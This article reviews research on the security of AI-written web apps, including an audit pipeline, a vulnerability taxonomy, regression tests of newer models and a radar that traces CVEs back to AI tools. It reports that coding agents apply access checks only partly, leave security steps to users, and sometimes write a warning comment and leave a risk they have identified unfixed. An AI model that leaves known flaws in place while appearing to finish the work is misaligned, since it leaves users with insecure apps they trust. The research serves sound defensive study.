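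A project counted as vibe-coded only if AI wrote its first change, more than 85% of its recorded changes and more than 85% of its lines. Many agents sign their changes, for example with "Co-authored-by: Claude". For unsigned changes, the researchers treated emoji, tidy bullet lists and unusual detail in the accompanying description as signs of AI. Some people write like that too, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

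A bigger problem is that these criteria show who wrote the code but not who checked it. A professional who reads every line from Claude Code can leave the same record as a physiotherapist who reads none. The physiotherapist would also have little reason to publish her code on GitHub, so the people behind these apps may know more about programming than she does. The audit therefore can't show how much worse, if at all, complete beginners' apps are.

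### From 9,353 reports to 1,471 vulnerabilities

In the earlier version, 1,170 of the web apps had a working public address, and the researchers audited a random sample of 200:

1. Copilot, running GPT-5.3-Codex, and Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, each audited every app twice, with a different set of security instructions each time. The four audits per app produced 9,353 reports.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 merged the duplicates and discarded reports that nobody could act on, which left 1,934.
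3. Another agent traced whether a visitor's input could reach the faulty code, and tried to write a harmless test for the live app. It discarded the clearly impossible attacks, leaving 1,513.
4. Two of the researchers separately examined the code and the live site for each remaining report. They counted a vulnerability only if both thought an attacker could exploit it, and ended up with 1,471.

The human reviewers rejected only 42 of the 1,513 reports that reached them, or less than 3%. This may be because the agents filtered the reports well, but the reviewers also read the AI's explanation before judging each case, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The audit may also have missed vulnerabilities, although Deng and colleagues compared their method with human analysis and a set of known vulnerabilities and concluded that it was unlikely to miss many.

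The 200 apps had an average of 7.4 vulnerabilities each. Apps with 2,000 to 20,000 lines of code averaged 4.7, while those with more than 100,000 averaged 13.2. The audited apps were much larger than the rest of the collection. Only a tenth of all the collected apps had more than about 22,700 lines, but 91 of the 200 audited ones had more than 20,000. Live apps may be larger, or the researchers may have counted lines differently for the two figures. Either way, 4.7 is probably a better estimate than 7.4 for a small booking site.

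### Eleven unprotected addresses

One of the apps, FrameOps, appears to process video. Its server answers requests at 11 web addresses, including one for extracting still frames and one for transcribing speech. At first, the server did not check who was making requests at any of them.

The agent later added a group of new addresses that all began with "/api/v1" and wrote a check that refused any request to them that lacked a valid key. The check was sound, but the agent applied it only to the new group, so requests to the 11 older addresses never went through it.

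An attacker could therefore send a video to the old transcription address without a key, and the server would transcribe it, presumably at the owner's expense. The owner would have seen nothing wrong, because the old addresses worked as before, and a test of the new ones would have shown the server correctly rejecting strangers' requests.

The same thing could happen on the booking site. If the physiotherapist's first version has an address that returns a patient's notes, and she later asks for a login, the agent might build a new notes page behind the login and leave the old address working. Deng and colleagues call this "incomplete change propagation", and in the earlier version it caused 185 of the 1,471 vulnerabilities.

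### What caused the vulnerabilities

The largest cause of vulnerabilities in the latest version is what the researchers call "hidden security rules", which account for 658 of the 1,186 (55%). These are requirements that an app must meet to be safe but that the user didn't mention and can't see, such as checking what visitors type before showing it on a page. Login limits, which were missing in Ong and Vikati's experiment, are another example.

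Another 72 vulnerabilities arose because the agent left a step to the user. In one project, the agent's code saved database backups as files and relied on the user to exclude them from the published code. The user published the backups, which contained people's names, email addresses and scrambled passwords.

Only 13 vulnerabilities came from technical details the model invented. In one case, the code called an encryption function that doesn't exist. The call failed, but the surrounding code caught the error and continued, so the app stored its secrets without effective encryption. Like invented package names, most such inventions cause visible failures and get fixed during development.

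Two researchers assigned the causes after reading the code, its history and any comments in it. These sources can show that a check is missing, but they are weaker evidence of why it is missing. When the researchers classed a rule as hidden, they were partly inferring what the user had asked for.

### Component, setting or the app's own code

The earlier version of the paper lists 922 of the 1,471 vulnerabilities in code that runs on the server, 369 in code that runs in the browser and 180 in configuration. The paper doesn't sort vulnerabilities into components, settings and the app's own logic.

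Only nine vulnerabilities (0.6%) were in the category for third-party software and how it reaches an app. This low count doesn't show that agents choose packages well, because an outdated package counted only if there was a known way to exploit it in that app. Most of the old versions that agents install would not have appeared in the results.

Settings account for at least 12% to 15% of the faults. The 12% covers configuration faults, except those involving third-party software. The 15% also includes faults in the code that the researchers classed as misconfiguration. Most of the configuration faults were cryptographic, a category that includes exposed passwords and keys, and 98 of these cryptographic faults were critical.

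The remaining 85% or so were in code written for the app. Broken access control was the most common type, with 530 cases across three-quarters of the apps. The researchers placed 439 of these in server code, but some may have been missing database rules, which could equally count as settings. Either way, a tool that checks only packages and versions would have missed nearly everything this audit found.

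### Whether newer models repeat the mistakes

For the latest version, Deng and colleagues chose 70 of the vulnerabilities and restored each project to its state before the mistake. They then asked an agent for the same feature, without mentioning the danger, and checked whether the vulnerability came back. They tested eight set-ups three times per vulnerability, for 210 runs per set-up. The first row is the baseline, and every other row changes one thing.

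| Set-up | Runs in which the vulnerability returned |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra with a short, non-expert request | 25.7% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent has a skill with security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
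| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

The baseline model avoided the original mistake about three times in four. This figure doesn't measure overall safety, because the researchers checked only for the original vulnerability and the agent may have introduced others. They also chose cases in which an agent had already made the mistake, and some of those agents might have avoided it on a second attempt.

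The physiotherapist could ask for production-ready code, which worked as well as the expert-written skill. But this request does not guarantee particular protections. In Singh's experiment, the plain request for a "production-ready" site never produced a limit on failed logins.

Technically detailed instructions made the results worse. The researchers interpret the agents' records as showing that the model followed these instructions literally and relied less on its own judgement. The physiotherapist would therefore be unwise to paste in a specification she had found online and didn't understand.

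Asking the agent to review its work cut the rate from 40% to 18% in the earlier version's experiment, which had 360 runs in total. The same request made almost no difference in the latest experiment, which had 1,680. *The Insecurity of Vibe-Coded Applications* still recommends a review step based on the earlier result.

In 90 of the 434 runs in which the vulnerability returned, the agent had identified the risk but often wrote a warning or a comment instead of fixing the code.

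### Escape's scan of 5,600 apps

Deng and colleagues could read the apps' code, whereas Escape, a company that sells security testing, examined many more apps from the outside in 2025. Escape's *Methodology* reports that about 5,600 apps together had more than 2,000 vulnerabilities, over 400 exposed secrets and 175 cases of exposed personal data, including medical records and bank account numbers.

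The company collected the web addresses of apps from Lovable's showcase, Reddit and Shodan, a search engine for devices and services on the internet. More than 4,000 of the apps it found came from Lovable, 449 from Create.xyz and 159 from Base44. Its scanner extracted keys and database addresses from the code that each site sends to browsers. It then tested whether those database addresses returned data without a login, and staff checked a sample of the findings by hand.

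Escape regards its totals as minimums because it avoided tests that might damage a site. It also left out sites it could recognise as health-related or educational, which would have excluded the physiotherapist's. The count of 400 secrets is harder to interpret because Escape doesn't make clear whether it includes any of the public Supabase keys in Lovable apps, which it describes as "exposed" although they are public by design.

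The *Methodology* gives no percentage of apps with a vulnerability. Particle.news' *Audits Expose Widespread Flaws in Vibe‑Coded Apps as Safety Tooling Ramps Up* attributes to Escape an estimate that roughly one in three had a serious flaw. Dividing the 2,000 vulnerabilities by the 5,600 apps gives 36%, but that is the share of vulnerable apps only if no app had more than one. If the vulnerable apps averaged eight each, as in the earlier version of Deng's audit, the 2,000 would come from about 250 apps, or less than 5% of the total.

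Two other widely quoted figures, that 65% of vibe-coded apps have security issues and 58% have a critical one, match those from a different scan. Andrei ran an automatic scanner on 100 public projects for *I Scanned 100 Vibe-Coded Apps for Security. I Found 318 Vulnerabilities* and used the results to promote his own scanning tool. His numbers are inconsistent, because he classes missing protection against cross-site request forgery as critical and reports it in 70% of the apps, yet says that only 58% had any critical vulnerability.

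### Tracing CVEs back to AI-written code

Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab) checks whether AI tools wrote the faulty code behind publicly known vulnerabilities. According to SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar*, software collects entries from CVE and similar catalogues and looks for the change that repaired each flaw. It then uses the project's history to find the earlier change that introduced the lines that were later repaired, and searches that change for the signatures of 40 AI tools. If it finds a signature, a language model judges whether the change caused the vulnerability.

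In MyTube, for example, a stranger could register a passkey (a replacement for a password) and gain administrator rights without logging in. The lab traced the flaw to code written by Claude Code.

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists 78 such vulnerabilities from May 2025 to 24 March 2026, 43 of them high or critical. Georgia Tech's April article *Bad Vibes* gives a total of 74, with about 18 in 2025 and 56 in the first three months of 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, there were six in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March.

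The radar linked 78 of the 46,831 entries it had scanned to AI, but it probably missed others, because only 24% of the entries came with a fix it could trace and many AI tools leave no signature. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, who works on the radar, said that the project OpenClaw has more than 300 security advisories and seems to be heavily vibe-coded, but the lab could confirm AI involvement in only about 20. Based on projects like this, he estimates that the true total is five to ten times the radar's count.

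The rise in early 2026 could mean that AI tools are writing less secure code, that they are writing more code, or that more of them leave signatures in it. Zhao says that Claude Code and Copilot dominate the list partly because they leave the clearest signatures.

The radar also misses most mistakes on sites like the physiotherapist's, because a mistake on one private website rarely gets a CVE. It mostly covers software that other people install, including packages an agent might choose for her. An AI tool's mistake could therefore reach her site through one of those packages as well as through her own agent's work.

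### No matched group of human-built apps

None of these projects audited similar apps that people had written without AI, so none can show whether AI made the apps less secure. The earlier version of Deng's paper found broken access control in 75.5% of the apps it audited and compared this with the 3.74% that OWASP reports for software in general, a difference of about 20 times. *The Insecurity of Vibe-Coded Applications* repeats this comparison as a finding, but the latest version of Deng's paper says that the OWASP rates are not intended for direct comparison. OWASP combines results from many organisations that test in different ways, and four AI audits of an app's complete code would probably find far more flaws in human-built software too.

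Some studies compare AI-assisted and human work, but they look at single changes to software, not whole apps. Particle.news reports that CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, analysed 470 pull requests on GitHub. Those written by AI had about 1.7 times as many issues as those written by people. Logic errors were 75% more common, and security vulnerabilities were up to 2.74 times as common. "Up to" suggests that 2.74 applies to the worst type of vulnerability, but IBM presents it as the ratio for security issues overall. IBM also cites a 2026 report by GitGuardian, a company that detects leaked passwords and keys, in which changes made with Claude Code exposed secrets more than twice as often as changes made by people alone.

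These comparisons, along with the smaller difference Singla found in vulnerable package versions, give reason to suspect that AI-assisted code is worse on average. But people may give AI different tasks from the ones they do themselves, and those who rely on it most may have less experience. A fair test would take small web apps built by people before coding agents existed, match them to AI-built apps by purpose, size and age, and put both groups through the same audit without telling the human reviewers which was which. Each of Deng and colleagues' four audits took about ten minutes per app, so most of the effort would go into finding matches and checking the results by hand.
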